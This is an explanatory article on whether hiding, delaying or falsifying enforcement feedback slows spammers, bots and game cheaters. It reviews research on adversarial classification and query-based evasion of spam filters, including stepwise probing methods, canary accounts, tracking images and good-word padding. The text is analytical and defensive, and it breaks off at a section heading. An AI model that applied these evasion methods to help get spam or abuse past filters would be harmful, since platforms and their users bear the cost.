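# Does Withholding Feedback Slow the Adaptation of Spammers and Bots?

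## What does enforcement tell an attacker, and what can a platform withhold?

In content moderation and computer security, withholding feedback means acting against a spammer, a bot or a seller of fake followers without letting them find out, or letting them find out only late, vaguely or wrongly. Spammers change their methods when a method stops working, but they cannot do so until they notice. Email providers, search engines, social networks and game companies have all tried some version of this practice. Its drawback is that honest users whom the platform penalizes by mistake cannot see a hidden decision either.

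### Classifiers and the people who try to beat them

Large platforms cannot read everything by hand, so they first use a classifier, a program that labels a message, an account or an action as "spam", for example, or scores how likely that label is. A written rule then turns the score into a response. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how this worked at Facebook, where the system ran 25 billion checks a day by March 2011. One rule printed in the paper sends a private message containing a link to the recipient's spam folder if a classifier for fake accounts returns a score above 0.41 and a classifier for bad links returns one above 0.74. Because this happens at the recipient's end, the sender need not notice anything.

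Classifiers miss some spam and also flag some honest posts, which are called false positives. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that the precision of its enforcement, meaning the share of actions that were correct, was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. So roughly one in eleven actions on Facebook affected something that broke no rule.

Spam filtering differs from most other uses of machine learning, such as search engines that learn what their users like, because spammers try to keep the filter from learning by hiding the patterns it detects. An adversary, or attacker, is someone who deliberately changes content or behaviour to get past moderation. An adaptation is a change an attacker makes in response to enforcement, in order to get past it. The study of classifiers that face adversaries is called adversarial classification.

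The attackers Stein and colleagues describe have money, full-time staff and botnets (networks of infected computers controlled by one operator). They use fake accounts to get around limits on individual accounts, raise a page's ranking with mass likes, and send spam. They also steal real accounts, which they use more carefully because the owners' friends trust them. The motive is mostly commercial. According to Meta, many fake accounts are used in spam campaigns and exist to make money.

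### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback is anything that lets an attacker tell whether the platform caught an attempt. The clearest kind is a notice, which tells a user that a post broke a rule and how to appeal. In March 2026, Meta released an AI assistant that helps people on Facebook see why the company took their content down, typically replying in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). A spammer with an account can presumably use it too.

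Mail servers report delivery problems to each other with error codes, some of them very specific. Google's *Gmail SMTP errors and codes* lists separate texts for messages that Gmail refuses because of the low reputation of the sending IP address (the numerical address of the sending machine), the low reputation of the sending domain, or the content or links inside. Another text warns of unusual amounts of unsolicited mail containing one of the sender's web domains. A company whose newsletter keeps bouncing needs this information to fix the problem. A spammer who reads the same text learns whether to replace the machine, the domain or the wording, without having to try each one.

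Enforcement can also give feedback without a message, as when a post fails to go up or a login page suddenly asks for a code sent by text message. A visible block is enforcement that refuses an action at once, so that the attacker sees it fail. Attackers can find ways around such obstacles. Koobface, a family of malicious software that spread through Facebook, got past the site's CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) by showing them to the owner of the infected computer, with a warning that the machine would shut down unless they solved the puzzle. Stein and colleagues saw it reach solving rates comparable to those of ordinary people, since the computers' owners were doing the solving.

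Losing an account is a slower signal, but an attacker with many accounts can compare the ones it lost with the ones that survived. Riot Games, which makes the shooting game Valorant, explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* how sellers of cheating software would use instant bans. They would change the cheat, get a new account, see whether it is banned, and repeat. Each round is a probe, an attempt made to learn how the filter responds, whether or not it delivers anything.

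The attacker's last source of feedback is results, such as views, clicks, replies, stolen passwords and sales. A platform controls the counters on its own pages but not the attacker's web server, where the clicks and orders arrive. Effective enforcement must eventually reduce the takings recorded there, so no platform can close this channel completely. Withholding feedback can still delay when the attacker notices the drop, and leave the cause unclear when they do.

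### Hiding, delaying, blurring, lying

Bursztein (2018), who worked on Gmail's defences at Google, gives the standard advice in *Attacks against machine learning*: keep feedback minimal, delay it as long as possible, and avoid returning detailed error codes or confidence values. Gmail's own error codes don't fully follow the last point, most likely because honest bulk senders need them.

In hidden enforcement, the platform acts without telling the attacker. Facebook's spam-folder rule is one example. The best known is the shadow ban, which keeps an account's posts visible to their author but hides them from some or all other users. In delayed enforcement, the platform acts hours or days after the behavior that triggered the action, or in batches, so that the attacker cannot match a ban to its cause.

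Blurring makes feedback less exact without removing it. Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, did this for years. If a vote-bot's operator could see that the bot's votes no longer moved the total, the operator would know that Reddit had detected it. Administrators therefore altered the visible totals but kept the net score accurate, a practice called vote fuzzing. The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system* reports that Reddit later dropped the totals and showed only the percentage of voters who liked a post. One complaint about fuzzing was that the invented downvotes made posts look less popular than they were.

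A defender can go further than withholding feedback and give false feedback to mislead the attacker, as when a mail server answers "address unknown" for an address that exists. A spammer who believes the answer may remove the address from their list, whereas silence would leave them unsure.

Alongside these defences, sites often ration probes by limiting how much one account or IP address can do in an hour. Bursztein points out that a side effect is a busy black market in accounts and IP addresses. The limit makes each probe more expensive but doesn't change what it reveals. Honeypots, which are decoy accounts or addresses with no honest use, instead give the defender information, since anyone who interacts with one reveals themselves.

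### The adversarial cycle

Stein and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and platform as a cycle of four phases. In Attack, a campaign is running and the platform has not noticed, so only the attacker's resources and the site's general rate limits limit it. Detect begins when the platform notices, and lasts while it trains a model or extends its list of bad links and deploys the result. In Defense, the response is live and the campaign has stopped working, but the attacker does not know it yet. Mutate begins when the attacker finds out, and lasts until a changed version gets through and the cycle starts again.

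Whichever side benefits from a phase lasting longer controls it. Stein and colleagues count Detect as the attacker's phase because spam is still reaching people, even though the platform's staff are busiest then. They count Mutate as the defender's because nothing gets through, even though the attacker is doing the work. The defender therefore wants Attack and Detect to be short and Defense and Mutate to be long, and the attacker wants the reverse.

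Suppose, with invented numbers, that Attack and Detect together last 8 hours, and Defense and Mutate together last 16. The campaign then earns money for a third of the time. If the platform doubles Defense and Mutate to 32 hours, the share drops to a fifth. If it instead halves Attack and Detect to 4 hours, the share also drops to a fifth. By this measure, secrecy that doubles the second pair of phases has the same effect as speed that halves the first.

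When an attack grows as it runs, four hours saved at the start are worth far more than four hours added at the end. In a phishing attack plotted by Stein and colleagues, messages lured people to a page that stole their passwords, and each stolen account then sent the same bait to its friends. The attack began with a small set of accounts and was growing exponentially within a couple of hours. The system caught it in hour 8, and volume fell as owners got their accounts back. The paper accordingly calls shortening the attacker's control "especially critical".

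Defenders can change the length of each phase in a different way. User reports and software that spots unusual behaviour shorten Attack, and tools for fast model deployment shorten Detect. Mutate gets longer when the filter relies on things that are expensive for attackers to change. Early phishing messages on Facebook had predictable subject lines. Once the filter learned these, the senders inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images, which cost them almost nothing. When Facebook began using the messages' source IP addresses, the senders had to move to botnets and worldwide proxy networks. A slide in *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011), a talk given a month after the paper, listed domains and web addresses as cheap and text as cheaper still.

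For Defense, Stein and colleagues recommend secrecy, which includes obscuring responses and "subverting attack canaries". Canaries are the test accounts or messages an attacker uses to check that a campaign still gets through. In their example, a suspected phishing account can still see its own phishing messages, but nobody else can. An attacker who logs in to that account sees nothing wrong. The remaining clues are that stolen passwords stop arriving and that any second account the attacker has set up to receive the bait doesn't get it. Canaries matter because hiding a message from its recipients doesn't fool an attacker who controls one of the receiving accounts. Stein and colleagues present this as design practice and do not report how many hours it gained them.

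In *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that attackers can automate Mutate, for instance with malware that alters its own code. But an attacker who can produce a new variant in seconds still needs feedback from the platform to find out which variant works. Withholding that feedback can therefore lengthen both of the defender's phases, Defense by hiding that the campaign has failed and Mutate by hiding why.

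### Detecting late and showing late

When a platform bans an account on the tenth day, outsiders cannot tell from the ban whether the platform found the account that day or on the first. The difference can matter a lot to users, depending on what the platform did between finding the account and banning it.

| Case | Platform knows | Users are protected | Attacker can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible block | early | early | at once |
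| Phishing messages that only the sender sees | early | early | when results fall or a canary goes quiet |
| Delayed ban | early | late | late |
| Late detection | late | late | late |

Riot Games' bans belong in the third row. The company says that it can often identify a cheater immediately but chooses to wait, because a delay keeps its detection methods valid for longer. It concedes that a few players have to play with the cheater in the meantime. In its *Vanguard x LoL Retrospective*, about the game League of Legends, the company reports that the number of games a cheater plays before a ban fell from more than 45 to fewer than 10. It also reports that most of the remaining delay is deliberate, so the earlier delay was largely due to slowness.

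According to Riot Games' *Vanguard x LoL*, the company blocks cheats outright where possible, but detects them silently and bans the player later where an open block would make the method too easy to inspect.

Facebook's engineers had more reason to act quickly. Stein and colleagues argue, using illustrative figures, that a filter with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rate applies to the users affected, today's filter makes 20 mistakes and tomorrow's makes 1,000, and waiting also exposes 100 times as many people to the attack. They also argue that the attack changes overnight, so the examples engineers would use to perfect the filter go out of date.

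This is a reason to act early, but not necessarily to let the attacker see the action. Hiding the phishing messages from their intended victims fully prevents the harm, while a delayed ban does not. The harm caused by a delay depends on how the abuse grows. A cheater spoils one match at a time, so waiting ten games to ban them spoils about ten games. A stolen account can be used to steal others, so leaving it active for a day to protect a detection method would let the attacker steal more people's passwords.

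### Slower learning, less harm, fewer attackers

When a company says that hiding enforcement "works", it may mean that attackers need more time or more attempts to find out what gets through. It may also mean that users suffer less harm, because fewer of them see spam, lose a password or meet a cheater. Or it may mean that there are fewer attackers, because some give up or never start.

Enforcement can slow attackers' learning, reduce harm or reduce the number of attackers, and any one of these can happen without the others. Riot's delay slows learning but allows more harm in the short run. An instant visible block reduces harm but speeds up learning. South Korea requires a national identity number for gaming, and Riot Games' *Vanguard hits new bans per second record* calls bans tied to that number remarkably effective at keeping cheaters out for longer. Those bans reduce the number of attackers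 without relying on secrecy.

Stein and colleagues argue that slower learning raises an attacker's costs, and that attacks stop when they become unprofitable. This is plausible, but the claim that higher costs lead to fewer attackers needs its own evidence, since a spammer whose margins shrink might instead send more spam or charge customers more.

The figures platforms publish seldom show which of the three has happened. Meta (2026), reporting under the EU's disinformation code, says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The increase could reflect more attackers, better detection, or the same attackers opening more accounts because their old ones are shut down sooner. Prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking the rules, comes closer to measuring harm, but it does not show whether any attackers have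 given up.

David Freeman, who worked on fake engagement at Facebook, argues in *The Abuse Uncertainty Principle* (2020) that a platform can use a metric to detect abuse or to measure it, but not both. Once a signal triggers bans, attackers have a reason to avoid setting it off, so a fall in the signal may mean only that they have learned how to avoid it.

Comparison groups offer a way around this. Facebook's system could apply a response to most users and suppress it for a small holdout group, and an experiment on Instagram used similar groups to compare delay with blocking. This design measures harm well but learning less well, because an attacker with accounts in both groups can also compare them.

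## How does an attacker work out a filter from its answers?

A spammer who learns that a message failed still has to find out which change would make it pass. The number of attempts this takes depends on the kind of filter, what the spammer can change and how much they learn from each answer. Researchers have calculated this number for several simple cases. The work began with a paper on email spam that assumes the spammer already knows the filter and so does not need its answers.

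### When both sides know everything

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and a spammer. In its experiments, the owner gains 1 point for each message sorted correctly, loses 1 for each spam that gets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each honest message blocked, depending on the run. The spammer gains 20 points for each delivered spam and nothing for a blocked one, and loses points for every change to the message, such as 1 point for adding a word.

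The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It weights each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if its total weight passes a threshold. The owner's payoffs determine the threshold. If the owner loses 10 points for blocking a legitimate message, the filter should block only messages that are more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. If the owner loses 1,000 points, the ratio rises to about 500.

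The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message's score below the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. When changes differ in cost and in effect on the score, finding that set is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general but manageable at this size. When every added word costs the same, the spammer can simply add the word that lowers the score most, then the next, until the message passes. If the disguise would cost at least the 20 points the spammer stands to gain, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

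An owner who knows how the spammer chooses disguises can then work out, for each incoming message, which spams would have ended up looking like it, and add up their probabilities. This makes messages with just enough innocent padding to pass look more suspicious. It also clears some honest mail, because a spammer would probably have disguised a message that looked like spam and was easy to disguise.

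Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. With no tampering and the 10-point penalty, the ordinary filter missed 94 spams. When a simulated spammer could add words, it missed all 481. The filter that allowed for the spammer's strategy missed 93 and blocked no honest messages, while the ordinary one had blocked two.

These results assume that each player knows the other's payoffs and that the spammer knows the weight of every word. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice. The model describes what a spammer can do after learning the weights. Such a spammer learns nothing from a bounce message, so the filter's owner gains nothing by hiding it.

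### Counting queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker can't see the filter's weights but can send it any message and observe whether it gets through, for example by writing to a test account behind the same filter. Each message sent, together with its result, is a query. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, both of which are easy to get for anyone with an inbox.

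The attacker also has an ideal message, the sales pitch they would send if there were no filter. Any change makes the message less useful to them, and removing the product's name does more harm than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek represent this loss as a cost, and call the lowest cost of any message that passes the filter the minimal adversarial cost. They measure a filter's weakness by the number of queries an attacker needs to find a message at that cost, or within a fixed multiple of it. An attack is efficient if this number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, which are the things the filter measures, such as whether a certain word is present. Trying every combination of 1,000 words, by contrast, would take 2^1,000 queries, a number with 302 digits.

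Some filters resist efficient attack. Suppose a filter lets through exactly two messages and blocks everything else. An attacker who knows the one that is less useful to them can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying everything. Such a filter would be unusable for email, but it shows that an efficient attack depends on the answer for one message giving information about others.

Linear filters are at the opposite extreme. They add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as naive Bayes does, so a feature has the same weight in every message. Lowd and Meek first take features that can vary smoothly, such as the share of capital letters in a message. The attack has four steps:

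1. Change the blocked message into the passing one, a feature at a time, sending each version. At some point the verdict flips, and the feature changed last must matter. This takes at most one query per feature.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message sits almost exactly at the threshold.
3. Move the same feature one unit to the safe side, which gives a message at a known distance from the threshold. Then change each other feature in turn until the verdict flips. A feature that has to move four units to use up the distance has a quarter of the weight.
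4. Divide each weight by what it costs the attacker to change that feature, pick the feature with the highest ratio, and change only that one in the ideal message until it passes.

Changing a single feature is enough because changing any other would cost more for the same reduction in the filter's score. The resulting message's cost is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible, where the attacker chooses ε. Greater precision takes few extra queries, since each further halving of the search range doubles it.

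Words are harder because each one is either in the message or not, so the attacker can't increase one gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word has any effect is NP-complete, so no known method avoids something like exhaustive search in the worst case. A word with a tiny weight changes the filter's answer only if the other words bring the score right up to the threshold, and finding such a combination can be extremely hard.

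An attacker can do well without fully working out the filter. In Lowd and Meek's method, the attacker starts from a message that passes and lists its differences from the ideal one. The attacker tries undoing each difference and leaves it undone if the message still passes, then tries replacing two differences with a single new one. The search stops when neither step works any more.

If every change counts equally, the method never makes more than twice as many changes as necessary. If a passing message existed with fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would do more than the two least helpful changes in the method's message combined, and the method would have replaced those two with that one. Against filters trained on real Hotmail messages, the method made at most 1.5 times the minimum number of changes.

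### Filters with curved boundaries

A linear filter divides messages with a straight boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to filters whose blocked or allowed messages form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. Some detectors of unusual activity work this way, allowing whatever lies within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

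Suppose the set of messages the filter blocks is convex, and the attacker measures a message's distance from the ideal one by adding up the changes to its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The messages within a given distance then form a diamond around the ideal message, with two corners per feature, one for raising it and one for lowering it. The attacker sends the filter the message at each corner. If the filter blocks them all, convexity means it blocks every message within that distance. If any gets through, the attacker can use that message, and then tries a smaller distance.

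If the attacker knows that the cheapest disguise costs between 1 and 16 units and is content to come within 10% of it, five rounds of search are enough. With 1,000 features there are 2,000 corners, so the whole search takes at most 10,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues give a refined version whose query count grows more slowly with the number of rounds. They also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features. So the more features a filter measures, the more queries even a perfect attacker needs in the worst case.

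An attacker needs to find only one message that gets past the filter and is close to the one they wanted to send. They don't have to reconstruct the filter's whole boundary, which would take exponentially many queries when the blocked set is a general convex set.

When the allowed set is the convex one, checking the diamond's corners is no longer enough, because the diamond can touch the allowed set between them. The best method Nelson and colleagues offer uses random walks through the allowed set, and the number of queries it needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. That is about 100,000 queries for ten features and a quadrillion for 1,000. The theory counts this growth as efficient, but no spammer could send a quadrillion queries.

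The difficulty also depends on how the attacker weighs changes to the ideal message. If the attacker uses straight-line distance, which favors many small changes over one big one, the corner method no longer works when the set of blocked messages is convex. Nelson and colleagues prove that any method then needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. For 100 features and a 10% margin, their formula gives more than 10^37 queries.

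These guarantees cover the hardest filter of each shape, and real filters may be easier to work out. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argue that the shape doesn't matter. If the owner could efficiently learn the filter from examples of spam and honest mail, the attacker can use the same algorithm to learn it efficiently from examples of its verdicts. The attacker's task is easier because some filter of the same type always reproduces the verdicts exactly, while none separates real spam from honest mail perfectly. The attacker's copy is accurate for the kind of mail it was trained on, but may be wrong about messages unlike any of that mail. Attackers can use such a copy, called a surrogate model, to test messages offline.

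### A thousand candidate words

An invented example shows how much a filter's answers help a spammer. The filter blocks any message that scores above 5, and the spammer's message scores 9. The spammer has a list of 1,000 words that could be added to it. Twenty of them each lower the score by 1.5 and the rest do nothing, but the spammer doesn't know which are which. The message needs three helpful words to get through, because two lower its score only to 6 and three lower it to 4.5.

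A spammer who gets no answers can only guess. Of the 166,167,000 ways to pick three words, 1,140 use only helpful ones. A spammer picking at random would send about 146,000 versions, on average, before one got through, and wouldn't know which one it was.

The spammer can't tell which words help by adding them one at a time to the original message, because even a helpful word lowers the score only to 7.5 and the filter blocks every version. The spammer needs a message that scores just over the threshold, and can make one with Lowd and Meek's first step, which is to swap in parts of a legitimate message until the filter lets it through and keep the last version that was blocked. Suppose that version scores 5.6. Adding any one helpful word then lowers the score to 4.1, and the message passes. After one query for each of the 1,000 words, the spammer knows all 20 helpful ones.

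Three words are enough, though, and testing words in random order finds the third helpful one after 143 queries on average, about a thousandth as many attempts as guessing takes. If the filter allows very long messages, the spammer can go faster by adding 500 words at once and repeatedly halving the batch, which isolates one helpful word in about ten queries.

A spammer who could see the score wouldn't need the message near the threshold, because each word's effect would be visible at once. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) discusses companies that sell access to a model, which a customer may try to copy. It notes that when the seller returns scores, an attacker can recover a logistic regression model, a common kind of linear classifier, with one more query than the model has features. With only yes/no answers,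 the paper's method needs about 2d log(1/ε) queries for d features and an error of ε, which is roughly ten times as many at an error of 0.01. Bursztein's advice to hide confidence values therefore helps, because an attacker needs several times as many queries to fully copy a linear filter, but copying it is still quite feasible.

### When some of the answers are wrong

A platform that can't hide its answers could falsify some of them. Suppose each answer in the example is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The spammer can repeat each test and count the passes. On average, a helpful word passes a share 1 − p of its tests and a useless word a share p, so the two shares differ by 1 − 2p. The random error in a measured share shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so the number needed to tell the two kinds of word apart grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)².

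This factor is 2.8 at p = 0.2, 25 at p = 0.4, and 100 at p = 0.45. At p = 0.5, the answers are random and the spammer learns nothing. Similarly, a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) shows that linear classifiers remain learnable when the rate of random errors is below one half, and that the effort required grows as a power of 1/(1 − 2p).

The factor of 2.8 describes only how the query count grows. The actual count depends on how sure the spammer wants to be. At p = 0.2, testing every word 21 times and going with the majority takes 21,000 queries and still misjudges about one of the 1,000 words. A spammer who needs only a few good words can use far fewer queries by retesting only the words that passed. The first 1,000 queries leave about 212 words, 16 of them helpful. Further rounds cut the list to about 52, 18, 10 and then 7 words, and nearly all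 of the last 7 are helpful. The total is about 1,290 queries, less than a third more than the 1,000 needed without noise.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured the effect of random answers at Amazon's prices for model queries. Learning most linear classifiers cost $0.09 without any defence and $3.65 when the server randomized its answers without regard to what the customer asked. Although this was a fortyfold increase, they conclude that changing answers with a small constant probability is not effective.

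Noise also harms users if the errors affect delivery itself. At p = 0.2, a fifth of all spam arrives and a fifth of honest mail disappears. To avoid this, the platform would have to falsify only what the sender sees, but a spammer with canary accounts can check what was delivered. Repeating a wrong answer every time someone sends the same message stops the spammer from averaging out the errors, but the spammer can vary some harmless filler and ask again.

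Carefully chosen errors hinder learning more than random ones. *Noise in Classification* (2020), a survey chapter, notes that even a small amount of noise placed by an adversary makes learning a linear classifier "notoriously hard in the worst-case". Here the platform would be the adversary and the attacker the learner. But a platform that also has to deliver mail can't always create the worst case. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that a defence which altered its answers depending on the query held up better against methods that choose their queries cleverly, but failed against ordinary learning from a large batch of examples. They suspect that a platform would have to give up some accuracy to prevent copying.

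Vorobeychik and Li analyse another form of randomness, in which the owner trains two different filters and picks one at random for each message. If the filters disagree on 10% of messages and the owner picks each half the time, the attacker's best copy gets about 5% of verdicts wrong. More queries help with independent errors, but they don't reduce this one. The error is smaller when the filters disagree less, however, and two good filters rarely disagree. If each makes mistakes on 1% of messages, they differ on at most 2%, and the attacker's error is at most 1%. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments, the advantage of randomising faded as the filters trained on more data and became more alike.

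They also find that the owner should usually either pick evenly between the two filters or always use the better one. Picking evenly suits targeted attacks. Always using the better filter is typically best against indiscriminate attacks, which include most bulk spam. A bulk spammer doesn't need every message to arrive, and if the owner picks evenly, a message that fools only one of the filters still gets through half the time.

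### Retraining, lost accounts and hidden features

Most of these models assume the filter stays the same while the attacker studies it. Lowd and Meek end by asking whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter today will still be useful tomorrow. In the 1,000-word example, if the filter learns to ignore the 20 helpful words, the spammer has to start again. Retraining protects users more when the filter changes before the spammer can finish testing, so a platform that retrains often benefits more from slow answers.

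A filter's owners can retrain it against simulated attacks before real ones arrive. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, train a filter, compute the best disguise for each known spam message, add the disguised versions to the training data as spam, and repeat until no new disguises appear, which usually took 5 to 20 rounds. On email from the Enron corporation, the retrained filters kept their accuracy against simulated attacks that badly damaged ordinary filters, and lost little accuracy on untampered mail. An attacker can still get past a retrained filter by making changes that the simulation leaves out.

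Retraining can also lead to a cycle. When Dalvi and colleagues ran their simulated game for many rounds, it never settled. Spammers padded their messages with the most innocent words, the filter learned to treat those words as suspicious, and spammers switched to others. Once the old words stopped appearing in spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, and spammers returned to them. Spammers may therefore benefit from keeping old lists of words that helped their messages get through.

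Attackers can also influence a filter that learns from incoming mail. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes attacks that only probe a filter from those that corrupt its training. In one example, a spammer wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages containing the same words in a different order, hoping the filter learns to accept them. A filter that only counts words can't tell these messages from the pitch. The spammer has to get the messages into the training data before the campaign starts, but doesn't need any answers from the filter.

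The models count queries but mostly assume that making them has no consequences for the attacker. Nelson and colleagues say that they ignore covertness, and that probes starting from the spammer's ideal message make the spammer's intentions easier to infer. In the example, the filter blocks 140 of the 143 queries used to find three helpful words. If the platform closes an account after ten blocked messages, the search uses up 14 accounts, and testing all 1,000 words would use up 98. Whether that stops anyone depends on the price of an account, which the query counts don't include.

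Finally, the theory assumes that the attacker knows which features the filter measures and can set them at will. Lowd and Meek call this an idealization. Nelson and colleagues add that an attacker must turn the desired combination of features back into a real email, which can be difficult. An attacker can easily guess that a filter looks at words, but the filter may also use information that the sender can't see in the message, as with Facebook's use of source IP addresses. Suppose the filter in the example adds 3 points for mail from the machines that the spammer uses for bulk campaigns, and the spammer runs the tests from a clean address. The spammer correctly identifies the helpful words, and the version with three of them passes. Sent from the campaign's machines, the same message scores 7.5 and the filter blocks it. The spammer now needs five words instead of three, but can't learn this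 by testing from the clean address.

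## What did withholding feedback do to email spam?

The theoretical query counts assume that the attacker gets an answer to every probe. Email spammers can get answers in several ways, and a provider has to block each one separately.

### How a spammer learns what happened

To deliver an email, the sender's machine connects to the recipient's mail server, gives a return address, and names the recipient before it sends any text. The server replies to each step with a three-digit code. The code 250 means that the step worked, a code starting with 4 means that the server refuses the message for now, and a code starting with 5 means that it refuses the message for good. If a server accepts a message and then finds that it can't deliver it, it emails a failure notice, or bounce, to the return address.

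Stringhini, Egele and colleagues explain in *B@bel* that a botnet's control server tells the infected computers what to send, and the computers report these codes back to it. If a mail server refuses a bot because its IP address is on a blacklist, the operator can stop using that bot until the listing ends. If the server is greylisting, which means refusing unfamiliar senders at first to see whether they try again, the bot can try again some minutes later. If the address doesn't exist, the operator can delete it from the list. This last reply is valuable because about 35% of the addresses that Cutwail, a large spam botnet, was mailing did not exist.

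A server that accepts a message can send the same 250 code whether it puts the message in the inbox or files it as spam. To tell the difference, a spammer can add a tracking image (or "web bug"), hosted on their own server at an address unique to each recipient. When the recipient's mail program displays the message, it fetches the image, and the spammer's server records the request. Wittel and Wu point out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that the request proves only that something opened the message. It might have been a person looking through the spam folder.

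A spammer can get a clearer answer from a canary account, which email marketers call a seed account, with the same provider. Sales are a slower signal, and they don't show which wording got through unless each version of the message has its own link.

### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter he had written that learns its word weights from one user's own mail. As he recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, he first added random words to a short spam message, without any feedback on which versions arrived. Only 0.04% of the versions got through.

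He then put a tracking image in the message and sent 10,000 versions to one user. Whenever the image showed that a version had arrived, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added to it. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile. Blocking remote images would have stopped this, because the second filter would have had nothing to learn from.

The test isolates the effect of feedback unusually well because the filter and the trick stayed the same. But it involved only one filter and one inbox, and the attack took ten thousand messages to reach one person. Graham-Cumming himself called it impractical.

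Mail programs began to block remote images. Atwood's *POPFile vs. POPFile* quotes Microsoft's explanation that Outlook Express stopped loading images from senders outside the user's address book because spammers used such images to confirm that an address was active. Blocking the images therefore hid from spammers whether anyone read mail at the address and whether the filter had let the message through.

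Image blocking protects a personal filter like POPFile better than a filter that a provider applies to all its customers. A spammer can't open an account behind one person's own filter, so a loaded image was the main way to learn that a message had got through. With a shared filter, the spammer can open an account and check whether test messages arrive.

A spammer can learn something about even a personal filter without any feedback. On a mailing list, a programmer suggested that Graham-Cumming could have avoided the 10,000 messages by taking words from web pages that mention the target's email address. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried it. His filter treated about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address as purely innocent, although the method worked less well than the tracking image.

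Wittel and Wu found that some filters fail against plain guessing. They made 1,000 versions of one short spyware-remover advertisement at each of several lengths. With 100 random dictionary words added, the filter SpamBayes labelled 22 versions spam and was unsure about the other 978. With 100 common English words instead, it passed 943 as legitimate. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test messages carried very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

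### Good words, with and without answers

The best measurement of how much a filter's answers help a spammer comes from *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a second 2005 paper by Lowd and Meek, who also worked out the query counts for linear filters. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to fit the labels as well as possible. They then estimated how many "good" words, meaning words typical of legitimate mail, a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

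A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess from public text which words make a message look legitimate. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. The most frequent words in news articles, conversation and online discussions helped, but the spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Picking words that are common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam worked much better.

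A spammer who gets feedback from the filter can test dictionary words one at a time, as in the 1,000-word example. The spammer can stop after finding the first good words, or send many more queries to find the strongest ones.

| Method | Words needed against naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed against maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no answers | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
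| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The top row understates how many words a guessing spammer would need in practice, because each figure uses the public word list that worked best against that filter, and a spammer who gets no answers can't tell which list that is. With the list drawn from Reuters news articles, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. With the list drawn from online discussions, a spammer needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

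Withholding feedback therefore made the spammer add several times as many words, but it did not keep the spam out. The extra words may not hinder the spammer much either. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) describes white text on a white background as a favourite way to hide good words from the reader. He also notes that some spammers had realised such tricks make their messages easier to spot.

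Whether the test messages are worth sending depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable to send 100,000 of them to find a word list that gets 10 million emails past a filter, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Large providers are therefore the most attractive targets for probing, and they are also where spammers can most easily open accounts.

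Graham-Cumming calls it vital that spammers get no feedback, and says that withholding it "trivially" defeats a query-based attack. But Lowd and Meek stress that spammers can find good words without sending any queries, so "no spam filter is safe", and the only remedy they know is frequent retraining. Graham-Cumming also recommends retraining.

In Lowd and Meek's test, padding spam with the words that most strongly signal legitimate mail cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for a naive Bayes filter and 99.9% for a maximum entropy filter. They then retrained both filters on a batch of 5,000 messages that included padded spam, giving that batch extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. But the spam in the final test used the same word lists as the spam in the retraining batch, so the result shows that a known list quickly loses its value, but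 not how fast a spammer would find another. Hiding the filter's decisions makes that search harder, since the spammer would have to go back to guessing.

### People against a filter that sometimes lies

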